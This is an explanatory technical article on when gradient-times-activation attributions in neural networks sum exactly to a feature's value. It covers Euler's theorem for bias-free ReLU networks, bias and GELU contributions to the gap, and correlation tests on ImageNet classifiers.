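# Completeness of layer-to-feature attribution: when the attributions add up to a feature's value

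## What is a complete layer-to-feature attribution?

A layer-to-feature attribution divides the response of a feature inside a neural network among the units of an earlier layer. The response is a number, such as how strongly an image classifier's detector for curved edges responds to a photograph. Each unit gets a positive or negative share, and the attribution is complete when the shares add up to the response. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) introduced the layer-to-feature form in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* to study how image models keep a feature from responding to the wrong images. Their rule for computing the shares does not guarantee completeness, so they had to check for it.

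### Networks, units and features

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a collection of units. For any given input, every unit holds one number, its activation. To get from one layer to the next, the network multiplies the activations by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results, and adds a learned constant called a bias. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the step for unit $j$ as

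$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i + b_j ,$$

after which a nonlinear function turns $z_j$ into the unit's activation. In the models that matter most here this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without some nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than one weighted sum plus a constant.

The gradient of a quantity with respect to a unit is the rate at which the quantity changes when that unit's activation changes slightly and the other units in its layer stay fixed. Standard software computes the gradients for all units in a layer in one backward pass.

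The simplest feature is a single unit. For example, unit 379 of the layer mixed3b in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to curves at a particular orientation. But a meaningful pattern may spread over several units, so Hamblin and colleagues define a feature as a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the layer's activation space, with one coefficient per unit. The feature's value, $f$, is the dot product of the layer's activations with $\mathbf{v}$, which is the sum of each activation times its coefficient. If $\mathbf{v}$ has a 1 for one unit and zeros elsewhere, $f$ is that unit's activation. A class logit, the score a classifier gives a class before softmax converts scores into probabilities, is also a feature under this definition.

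### The attribution vector and its sum

Take an earlier layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The attribution vector $S$ has one entry per unit, the unit's activation times the gradient of $f$ with respect to it, and the attribution sum $E$ adds the entries up:

$$S_i = h_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}, \qquad E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i .$$

The attribution is complete if $E = f$. The difference $f - E$ is the gap.

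The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, so we multiply it by the unit's activation to estimate how much the unit contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a saver's capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money adds far more capital in the second investment. But if the saver has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the products of gradient and investment are 1,050 and 100, which add up to the predicted capital of 1,150.

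The same arithmetic works inside a network. Suppose an earlier layer has three units with activations $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 1$ and $h_3 = 2$, and the next layer has two units that compute $u_1 = 2h_1 - h_3$ and $u_2 = h_2 - 2h_3$, with no biases and no ReLU. The feature is the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)$, so its value is $f = u_1 + u_2 = 4 - 3 = 1$. In terms of the earlier layer, $f = 2h_1 + h_2 - 3h_3$, and the gradients are the coefficients.

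| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| Sum | | | 1 |

The attributions add up to the feature's value whatever the activations are, because the coefficients of a linear function are its gradients. More linear layers in between would change only the coefficients.

People want completeness because it lets them read positive and negative attributions as amounts that cancel. Here, an excitation of 7 and an inhibition of 6 leave 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as the property that gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) likewise links completeness to reading each attribution as a portion of the change in the function's value.

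Attributions can add up to the correct total and still have the wrong signs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For the three units above, the rule gives 6/13, 1/13 and 6/13. These add up to 1, but the third unit gets the same positive credit as the first, even though it pushes the feature down.

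A second requirement, linearity, rules out such a split. It says that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models should be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. The absolute-size rule violates this because, when the three terms of $f$ are treated as separate models, it returns 6, 1 and −6, which is not what it returns for their sum. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), any attribution for a linear model that is complete and linear, and also satisfies a condition called sensitivity, is gradient times input. So in the linear case, $S$ is the only split that meets all three conditions.

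### Why the value comes before the ReLU

If the third unit's activation rises from 2 to 3, the feature's value drops to −2, with attributions of 6, 1 and −9. Suppose we then apply a ReLU to the feature and attribute its output instead. The output is 0 and stays at 0 under any small change to the three units, so all the gradients and attributions are zero. This attribution is technically complete, since three zeros add up to zero, but it is useless because a feature that strong inhibition has switched off looks the same as one that nothing in the input affects.

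In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a toy example of a unit in a system that predicts heart attacks. The unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\,x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ stands for chest pain and $x_2$ for pain that worsens with breathing and movement. When the patient has both, the weighted sum is −0.1, the ReLU returns 0, and gradient-based methods give both symptoms an importance of zero. Before the ReLU, the attributions are 0.9 and −1, which shows a conflict between the symptoms that a doctor would want to know about. They also analysed multilayer perceptrons (plain, fully connected networks), where an average of 49% of neurons took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglected.

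A second nuisance arises at the threshold. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider one ReLU unit with a bias of −10. When its input $x$ is below 10, the attribution to $x$ is zero. Just above 10, the attribution jumps to slightly more than 10, although the output is barely above zero. If we instead attribute the value before the ReLU, the attribution to $x$ is always $x$, so there is no jump.

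For these reasons, $f$ always means the value before any ReLU on the feature. One drawback is that $f$ then distinguishes between −2 and −20, while the layers above receive 0 in both cases. Hamblin and colleagues similarly point out that when images drive a feature far below zero, the ReLU discards that information, so it's unclear what such images mean for the network. This choice also doesn't affect ReLUs between the earlier layer and the feature, whose zero gradients still enter $S$.

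The same reasoning favours attributing a classifier's logits rather than its probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues apply a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, to $x_1 + x_2$. With $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, their method (DeepLIFT, described below) assigns 0.5 to $x_1$. With both inputs at 100, it assigns 0.25 to each, even though $x_1$ now adds twice as much to the logit. The attributions add up to the correct total in both cases, but they can't be compared across inputs.

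### With and without a baseline

The literature states completeness in two forms. One asks the attributions to add up to the value itself, the other to the difference between the value and what it would have been at some reference point, the baseline $h'$:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(h) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_i A_i = f(h) - f(h').$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For an object-recognition network, they use a black image to represent absence. They also recommend choosing a baseline where the network's score is close to zero, because the score then nearly equals its difference from the baseline score, and the baseline can be ignored.

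Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times activation has an implicit baseline, the point where all activations are zero. In the three-unit example, $f$ is 0 at that baseline, so both forms hold. If we add a bias of 4 to the feature, its value rises to 5 while $E$ stays at 1, because the bias belongs to none of the three units. The attribution then falls short by 4 under the first form but is still exact under the second, since $f$ at the zero baseline is 4 and $5 - 4 = 1$. We use the first form to test $S$ and $E$, so the gap is measured against the feature's full value.

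Gradient times activation fails under both forms for some functions. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the value is 1 but the gradient is 0, so $E$ is 0 and the gap equals the whole value.

The choice of baseline also affects how much of the total each input receives. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), using integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets 1/2. With (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both attributions are complete because each adds up to the product's rise from 0 to 1, but they explain that rise from different starting points.

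### Conservation, summation-to-delta, efficiency

The requirement that shares add up to a total is older than neural-network interpretability and has several names. The oldest, efficiency, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together, and one of his conditions was that the payments add up to the earnings. In his solution, each player receives the average amount they add to the earnings when they join, across all possible joining orders. This becomes an attribution method when the inputs are treated as players and the network's output as the earnings. Sarpong and Commey list efficiency and completeness as a single axiom.

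Bach and colleagues arrived at the same idea differently. Their layer-wise relevance propagation treats the classifier's output as relevance and passes it down layer by layer to the pixels, keeping the total the same at every layer. They call this constraint a conservation law. Positive relevance is evidence that what the classifier detects is present, and negative relevance is evidence against it. Because the total is conserved, any bias must be assigned to the units. In their linear example, each of the $V$ inputs receives an equal share of the bias, $b/V$, in addition to its own term, whereas $S$ does not transfer the bias to the units.

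DeepLIFT came next. It compares every activation with its value on a reference input. The first paper on it, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), requires the contributions to a neuron to add up to that neuron's difference from its reference value, a property it calls "summation to δ" (delta). The requirement covers any full, non-redundant set of neurons that determines the target, so it already applies to neurons in the middle of a network. A year later, Shrikumar and colleagues stated the property, now written "summation-to-delta", for neurons in "some intermediate layer or set of layers".

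Sundararajan and colleagues named the property completeness, and they credit earlier work on DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation with recognising it as desirable. They regard it as a sanity check, and as clearly worth having when someone uses the network's score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, rather than just to pick the top label. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also from 2017, placed DeepLIFT in a general class of additive methods, which explain an output as a constant (for DeepLIFT, the output at the reference) plus one term per input. Sarpong and Commey call the corresponding condition local accuracy.

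Conservation and summation-to-delta each imply completeness, and the methods behind them differ mainly in how they divide the total. But Ancona and colleagues prove that one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same attributions as gradient times input whenever all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. The ingredients of $S$ were therefore familiar by 2024, but Hamblin and colleagues changed where the attribution starts and ends. Earlier work had found that plain gradient times input is not complete when it attributes a class probability to pixels. Hamblin and colleagues suggested that it might come close between two internal layers, away from the softmax and the raw pixels. DeepLIFT's rules guarantee the correct sum, whereas Hamblin and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient and treated completeness as something to test by experiment. They needed the sum to hold at least approximately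 to find what they call maximally tense images, which excite and inhibit a feature at the same time.

### Other meanings of "completeness"

Two neighbouring lines of research use "completeness" in a different sense. In one, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) explains predictions through human-readable concepts and defines completeness as how sufficient a set of concepts is to account for the model's predictions. This definition concerns the information in the concepts and doesn't require their contributions to add up to a total.

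Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give the two senses of completeness separate names. Model completeness is how well the best possible function of the concepts could reproduce the model's outputs. Attribution completeness means that the concepts' attributions, together with a baseline value, add up to the output. In their framework, a small auxiliary model compresses a layer into a few concepts and rebuilds the layer from them. If everything after the compression is a weighted sum plus a constant, gradient times input adds up exactly to the prediction made from the rebuilt layer. That prediction can differ from the original one, so an explanation can have exact sums and still lose information. They tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with four rebuilding methods that meet this condition. The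 sums matched the rebuilt predictions up to rounding error, and all the remaining disagreement with the original model came from the rebuilding.

The other use is in research on circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that together carry out some behaviour. A circuit is complete if it contains every component that matters for the behaviour, including backups that take over only when another part fails. If a backup has zero activation on a given input, its entry in $S$ is also zero, so the attribution can add up exactly to the feature's value without revealing that the backup exists.

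## Why should the sum equal the feature's value?

Hamblin and colleagues argue that the attribution sum $E$ should be close to the feature's value $f$ because the two are equal in a linear model, and in a nonlinear model the sum is a linear approximation to the value. This argument doesn't establish how good the approximation is. In ReLU networks, the gap $f - E$ is exactly the total contribution of the network's biases. Curved activation functions add a second kind of error, which is harder to determine.

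### A single linear step

Suppose the feature is a weighted sum of the earlier layer's activations plus a constant. Mathematicians call such a function affine:

$$f(h) = \sum_i w_i h_i + c .$$

The gap is the constant $c$, as with the bias added to the linear example earlier. It is the same for every input, so $E$ still ranks images in the same order as $f$.

Gradients alone can't recover the constant $c$. Adding 100 to $c$ raises the feature's value by 100 but leaves every gradient unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that an affine function of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, so $D$ numbers can't summarise them all.

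We could instead distribute the constant among the units, as layer-wise relevance propagation does, but then units with no influence on the feature can receive credit. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that this is unavoidable, using a function that always returns the same nonzero number $c$. The sensitivity condition requires an input that never affects the output to get an attribution of zero. No input affects this function's output, so the attributions add up to zero, not $c$. Therefore, no method can satisfy this condition and also produce attributions that add up to the full value of every function.

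### ReLU layers without biases

Most features of interest lie several layers above the units we attribute them to, with ReLUs in between. If none of those layers has a bias, the attributions sum exactly to the feature's value despite the ReLUs.

The proof starts from what happens when we multiply all the activations in the earlier layer by the same positive number $k$. Every weighted sum in the next layer grows by the factor $k$. The ReLU preserves the factor, since $\max(kz, 0) = k \max(z, 0)$ for positive $k$. The same thing happens at each later layer, and the feature is itself a weighted sum, so

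$$f(kh) = k\, f(h) \quad \text{for all } k > 0 .$$

Functions with this property are called positively homogeneous of degree one. Max pooling and average pooling, which image models use to shrink their layers, also have it. So do Leaky ReLU and PReLU, two variants of ReLU that let through a fraction of each negative value. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) lists both alongside the ordinary ReLU.

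Now differentiate both sides with respect to $k$. The right side gives $f(h)$. By the chain rule, the left side gives each activation times the gradient at the point $kh$:

$$\sum_i h_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}(kh) = f(h) .$$

Setting $k = 1$ turns the left side into $E$, so $E = f$.

This is a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) states the theorem as an equivalence and applies it to deep ReLU networks without biases. Because the theorem is an equivalence, $E$ must differ from $f$ on some inputs if the feature's value doesn't scale in proportion to the activations. We can check for this without computing gradients, by rescaling a layer's activations and seeing whether the feature's value changes by the same factor.

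The result also follows from how ReLUs work. For a given input, each ReLU is either on, and passes its value along unchanged, or off, and passes zero. Once we know which ones are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum of the earlier layer's activations, with no constant term if there are no biases. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes this sum as $f = \sum_i w_i(h)\, h_i$, where the weights depend on the input. The gradient gives the weights for the current input.

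Trained networks without biases scale as the theory predicts. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) reports a test on a network that removes noise from photographs. Multiplying the input by factors between 0.3 and 6.1 scaled the output by the same factor, with a relative error below 0.0001, which is rounding error. Adding a normalisation layer raised the error to about 0.9.

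### Putting the biases back

Almost all standard networks have biases, and a bias breaks the scaling argument because it stays the same when the activations grow. Srinivas and Fleuret handle this by treating each bias as the weight on an extra unit whose activation is always 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so Euler's theorem applies to it. Its total now includes the attributions of the extra units:

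$$f = \sum_i h_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} + \sum_m b_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f - E = \sum_m b_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m} .$$

The gradient with respect to a bias equals the gradient with respect to the weighted sum it belongs to, since adding a little to either has the same effect. Each bias therefore contributes its value times the strength of its connection to the feature. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proved the same formula in the same year in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, while trying to explain why networks that resist small malicious changes to an image also have gradients that look more like the image.

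*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) expresses the connection as a product of weight matrices, with a zero wherever a ReLU is off. A bias reaches the feature only along active paths, where every ReLU between them is on.

A small network shows all of this in numbers. The earlier layer has activations $h = (2, 1, 1)$, and three hidden units lie between it and the feature:

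$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + 2h_2 - h_3 + 0.5) = 3.5 \\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 1) = 0 \\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + 2h_3 - 1) = 2 \\
f &= 2u_1 - u_2 - 1.5u_3 + 0.2 = 4.2
\end{aligned}
$$

The second hidden unit is off, because its weighted sum is −1. Only the first and third carry any gradient. For $h_2$, for example, the gradient is $2 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 1 = 2.5$. The full gradient is $(2, 2.5, -5)$, so $S = (4, 2.5, -5)$ and $E = 1.5$. That is far from 4.2, and the four biases account for the gap of 2.7:

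| Where the bias enters | Bias | Gradient there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| $u_2$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $u_3$ | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| $f$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | | 2.7 |

More than half of the gap comes from the negative bias on $u_3$. That unit inhibits the feature, so the bias weakens the inhibition and raises $f$ by 1.5. The attribution vector shows an inhibition of 5 from the third input unit, but not the bias that offsets part of it.

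Srinivas and Fleuret's formula also explains the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $E$ is 0 at $x = 2$ although the value is 1. The ReLU is off, so its bias contributes nothing, and the formula assigns the entire output to the outer constant.

If we delete the biases from the three-unit network, the feature's value at $h$ becomes 1.5, the same as $E$. The second hidden unit's weighted sum is now exactly zero, where the ReLU has no well-defined slope. Software normally uses a slope of 0 there, which gives $S = (4, 2.5, -5)$. A slope of 1 would give $S = (6, 1.5, -6)$. The choice changes the individual shares, but they still add up to 1.5 because the unit's contribution is the slope times zero.

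### Which biases count

Grabska-Barwińska extends the formula to every layer of a classifier. If we attribute to layer $l$, only the biases of later layers contribute to the gap. The biases up to layer $l$ have already affected its activations, so the attribution vector includes their effect. In the paper's example, the image classifier VGG-16 gives a logit of 23.7 for a photograph of a gazelle. This number is exactly the sum of the attributions at layer 6 and the bias contributions of layers 7 to 16, which is one of many exact ways to split it.

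This gives a reason to expect better sums between internal layers than from the pixels, since fewer biases lie in between. But having fewer biases doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, because biases can cancel. Consider a network that copies a number $x$ in a roundabout way:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - x), \qquad f = 10 - u .$$

For any $x$ below 10, the output is $x$. At $x = 3$, the feature's value is therefore 3, and the hidden unit has activation 7. If we attribute $f$ to the input, $E$ is 3 and the gap is zero, because the two biases contribute −10 and +10, which cancel. If we attribute $f$ to the hidden unit, $E$ is −7 and the gap is 10, because only the outer bias counts.

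Grabska-Barwińska hypothesizes that trained networks use biases in this way, which could explain an odd result in ResNet-50. For the gazelle photograph, the logit was 18.3, but the attribution sums were negative at many layers. Grabska-Barwińska then shrank all the biases to zero and retrained the network to match the original outputs. The new network gave a logit of 20.2, and the attributions added up to 20.2 at every layer, as Euler's theorem requires.

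### How the gap changes with the input

Etmann and colleagues describe the gap in a ReLU network as locally constant, meaning it changes only when the input crosses into a region where a different set of ReLUs is active. Within one region, $f$ and $E$ therefore change by the same amount.

We can watch this happen in the three-unit network by multiplying $h = (2, 1, 1)$ by different factors.

| Factor | $f$ | $E$ | Gap | Gap as a share of $f$ |
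|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3 | 2.7 | 47% |
| 10 | 17.7 | 15 | 2.7 | 15% |

At a factor of 1/3, the third hidden unit switches on. The feature's value stays continuous there, at 3.2, but the sum drops from 2 to 0.5, so the gap jumps from 1.2 to 2.7. Above 1/3 no unit switches, and the relative error shrinks as the activations grow.

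The gap measures only the biases' direct contribution to the feature. Biases also affect which ReLUs are on, so deleting them can change $f$ by a different amount. The table shows this at a factor of 0.2, where the gap is 1.2 but deleting the biases would turn on the third hidden unit and reduce $f$ by 2.1, to 0.3.

If we keep scaling up the same input to any ReLU network, a single affine function eventually describes the network along that direction. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses this fact. The gap is the constant in that function, so it stops growing, and the relative error tends to zero unless the weighted part cancels to zero.

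Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved a stronger result for wide networks with random weights, such as untrained networks. With high probability, such a network and the same network without biases have similar gradients at all sufficiently large inputs. Without biases, the attributions add up exactly to the output, so the difference between the original network's attribution sum and that bias-free output must be small relative to the size of the input.

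Their proof follows the on-off states of the ReLUs. The biases can shift the activations only by a limited amount, however large the input is, while the activations themselves grow with the input. Eventually the biases are too small to flip more than a small fraction $\delta$ of the units in any layer. The result applies when the length of the input vector is at least

$$C \cdot 3^L \cdot \lambda' \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\delta} ,$$

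where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $\lambda'$ reflects the size of the largest bias, and $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The factor $3^L$ appears because the proof allows each layer to triple the disturbance from the layer below. It is 27 for three hidden layers but more than 14 million for fifteen, so the theorem is more informative about layers that lie close together. The layers must also be much wider than the input, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the cube of the depth.

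Neither result covers training, which changes the weights and biases together. In trained networks the gap can be small or large. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) splits the output of a trained denoiser into a linear part and a net bias. The net bias was small at the noise levels used in training but rose sharply outside that range. This is consistent with the scaling argument, because extra noise changes an input's pattern as well as its size, and can switch many ReLUs on or off.

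A large bias contribution can also decide a prediction. *B-cos* networks are image classifiers whose layers apply linear maps that depend on the input. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) compares the two highest logits in several such models, and in some of them the bias accounts for most of the difference. An attribution to the inputs alone then leaves out most of why one class scored higher than the other. Batch normalisation is one source of these biases.

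### Curved activation functions

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth curve, commonly GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal random variable is below $z$. At $z = 1$, GELU's value is 0.841 and its slope is 1.083. Slope times input is therefore 1.083, which is 0.242 more than GELU's actual value, even though there is no bias.

Srinivas and Fleuret treat the difference as an implicit bias. If we draw the tangent to the curve at $z$, the implicit bias is the height at which the tangent crosses the vertical axis:

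$$\beta(z) = \sigma(z) - z\,\sigma'(z) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\sigma'$ its slope. For a ReLU the tangent always passes through the origin, so $\beta$ is zero. For GELU a short calculation gives $\beta(z) = -z^2 \varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The implicit bias of a GELU is therefore never positive. Its size peaks at 0.294, when $z$ is about 1.41 or −1.41, and it fades to almost nothing for large inputs, where GELU looks like a ReLU.

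A sigmoid behaves much worse. At $z = 5$ its value is 0.993, but it is so flat there that slope times input is only 0.033. Nearly all of the output is implicit bias, and that share grows with the input. This flattening makes probabilities poor targets for attribution.

In a network with curved activation functions, the gap is the contributions of the ordinary biases plus each unit's implicit bias times the gradient with respect to that unit's output. If we replace the three ReLUs in the running network with GELUs, the feature's value at $h = (2, 1, 1)$ is 4.425 and the sum is 1.133. The gap is 3.292, of which the ordinary biases contribute 2.747 and the implicit biases 0.545. The second hidden unit, which the ReLU had switched off, accounts for 0.242 of the implicit part.

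This version of the formula is less informative than the one for ReLU networks, because Srinivas and Fleuret count anything the gradient leaves out as an implicit bias, so the two parts add up by definition. Implicit biases also change continuously with the input, so the gap no longer stays constant within a region. The formula still helps locate the error, since it shows how much each unit adds to the gap.

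### A bound from curvature

For smooth functions, we can bound the error without analyzing the network unit by unit. If the gradient changes little between the zero point and $h$, the gradient at $h$ gives a good estimate of the total change in $f$ between those points.

Let $M$ be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which means that the gradients at two points differ by at most $M$ times the distance between the points. The rise of $f$ along the straight line from 0 to $h$ is

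$$f(h) - f(0) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(th) \cdot h \; dt ,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the vector of gradients. The attribution sum uses the final gradient throughout, $E = \nabla f(h) \cdot h$. At position $t$ on the line, the distance to $h$ is $(1 - t)\lVert h \rVert$, so the two gradients differ by at most $M(1-t)\lVert h \rVert$. Adding up these differences along the line gives

$$\bigl| f(h) - f(0) - E \bigr| \;\le\; \int_0^1 M (1-t) \lVert h \rVert^2 \, dt \;=\; \frac{M}{2} \lVert h \rVert^2 .$$

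This is the error bound in Taylor's theorem, applied from $h$ back to zero. We can't improve the constant in general, because the single-input function $f(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} M h^2$ meets the bound exactly. The bound is for completeness relative to a zero baseline, so to compare $E$ with the full value $f(h)$, we also have to account for $f(0)$, which is usually nonzero because of the biases.

Kůr and colleagues prove a version for concept attributions, averaged over a set of inputs. They bound the root mean square error by $M$ times the square root of the average of $\lVert C \rVert^4$, where $C$ is the vector of concept activations. For gradient times input alone, their proof gives the smaller constant $M/2$. The general bound uses $M$ because it also covers insertion, which measures how much the output rises when one concept is added to the zero baseline, and occlusion, which measures how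 much the output falls when one concept is removed.

Curvature limits the individual shares as well as the total. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* considers methods that are complete with respect to a baseline, linear, sensitive, and stable under small changes to the model. For inputs between 0 and 1, any such method differs from gradient times input by an amount proportional to the number of inputs and the maximum curvature, so these methods nearly agree with $S$ when the function is nearly linear.

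ReLU networks violate the assumption behind both bounds. At a kink, the gradient jumps by a fixed amount over zero distance, so no finite $M$ exists. In the running network, the gradient jumps from $(2, 4, -2)$ to $(2, 2.5, -5)$ when the third hidden unit switches on. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proposes approximating a ReLU network with smoothed versions, but closer approximations have sharper bends, which make $M$ larger.

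For ReLU networks, the bias formula instead gives the error relative to a zero baseline, which is the gap at $h$ minus the gap at zero. In the running network $f(0) = 1.2$, so the feature rises by 3 from the baseline, while $E$ is 1.5. The 1.5 difference comes entirely from the third hidden unit, which is off at zero and on at $h$. With one hidden layer, only units that switch on or off between the two points cause error, and the size of their biases determines how much.

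The same reasoning helps to interpret the ResNet-50 experiment by Kůr and colleagues. They found that the sums were exact, up to rounding error, with four affine decoders, which rebuild the layer from the concepts. They used 5, 25 or 50 concepts and 25,000 images for each of three random seeds.

They also tried a nonlinear decoder. With gradient times input, the sum of the attributions differed from the score computed from the rebuilt layer by at most 0.25 on average. The bound on the total error, which also allows for error in rebuilding the layer, was between about 1,700 and 2,750. That is two to three orders of magnitude above the errors they measured, so the bound was useless as a guide to the actual error.

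The nonlinear decoder contains a ReLU layer, so strictly the bound doesn't apply to it. Kůr and colleagues estimated $M$ from pairs of nearby points, which always gives a finite number, and their estimates of the bound varied by up to 40% between seeds. Homogeneity is a better explanation for the small error. The decoder is a ReLU network and the rest of the model is affine, so gradient times input can miss only the change in the biases' contribution between zero and the actual concepts. The errors of insertion and occlusion aren't limited in this way, and with 50 concepts they reached 3.5 and 4.5.

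## How well does the sum match in trained image models?

In a ReLU network, the gap between a feature's value and its attribution sum is the total contribution of the biases. Theory doesn't determine how much that contribution varies in a trained network, so Hamblin and colleagues tested the match on class logits in several convolutional image classifiers. In most layers, the attribution sum $E$ follows the logit almost perfectly across images. The match is weaker in the earliest layers and very poor at the pixels. It is also much worse in models with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their average and spread.

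### The test on logits

Hamblin and colleagues ran each model on the whole validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image classifiers. The set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. They picked 20 logits at random and computed $E$ for every image and logit, at each ReLU layer and at the pixels. One backward pass from a logit gives the gradients at all layers, so testing many layers takes little more computation than testing one. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between $E$ and the logit across images.

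The correlation is close to 1 through most layers, falls in the earliest ones and collapses at the pixels. Hamblin and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, plot the correlations but don't give values in the text. An appendix also reports Spearman correlation and L1 distance, and includes models with batch normalisation, for which the match is markedly worse.

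No published work seems to have repeated the test. The closest later paper, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026), also attributes logits to hidden layers across all 50,000 validation images, using ResNet-50. But Melander and colleagues consider activation times gradient prone to noisy fluctuations, so their standard method is integrated gradients, which is complete by design. When they varied the method, they looked at how sparse the attributions were and found them sparser than the activations each time.

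Some of the agreement that Hamblin and colleagues found was certain in advance. A logit is an affine function of the last hidden layer's activations, so the gap at that layer is the same for every image and the correlation is exactly 1. ResNet-50 averages its last ReLU layer over all image positions before computing the logits. Averaging is linear, so the correlation at that ReLU layer must also be 1. Only the correlations at layers below it test the approximation.

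The correlation also depends on the choice of images. For any given logit, only 50 of the 50,000 images show its class, so the correlation mostly reflects how the logit varies among images of other classes. That suits a study of inhibition, but it makes the test insensitive to errors on the class itself. Suppose a logit averages 0 on other images, with a standard deviation of 2, and equals 15 on images of its own class. If $E$ were exact on all the other images but 0 on those 50, the correlation would still be 0.97.

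### What a high correlation hides

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope and height. For example, suppose a logit takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on five images, and we compute $E$ at three hypothetical layers:

| Logit | $E$ with a constant gap | $E$ at half scale | $E$ with an irregular gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
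| 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| **Pearson correlation** | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Average size of gap** | 5 | 3 | 1.6 |

The layer with the lowest correlation has the smallest errors. At the first layer, the correlation is perfect even though the attributions have a negative sum for two images with positive logits.

We can work out exactly which gaps lower the correlation. Let $g = f - E$ be the gap, $k$ its standard deviation across images divided by that of $f$, and $\rho$ the correlation between $g$ and $f$. Substituting $E = f - g$ into the definition of the Pearson correlation $r$ gives

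$$r = \frac{1 - \rho k}{\sqrt{1 + k^2 - 2\rho k}} .$$

A constant gap has $k = 0$, so $r = 1$. If $E$ has the wrong scale, the gap is proportional to $f$, so $\rho = 1$ and $r$ is still 1 for any $k$ below 1. A gap therefore has to vary between images to lower the correlation, and at least some of the variation must be unrelated to the feature's value. If it is all unrelated, $\rho = 0$ and the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{1 + k^2}$:

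| Spread of the gap relative to the spread of $f$ | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 |

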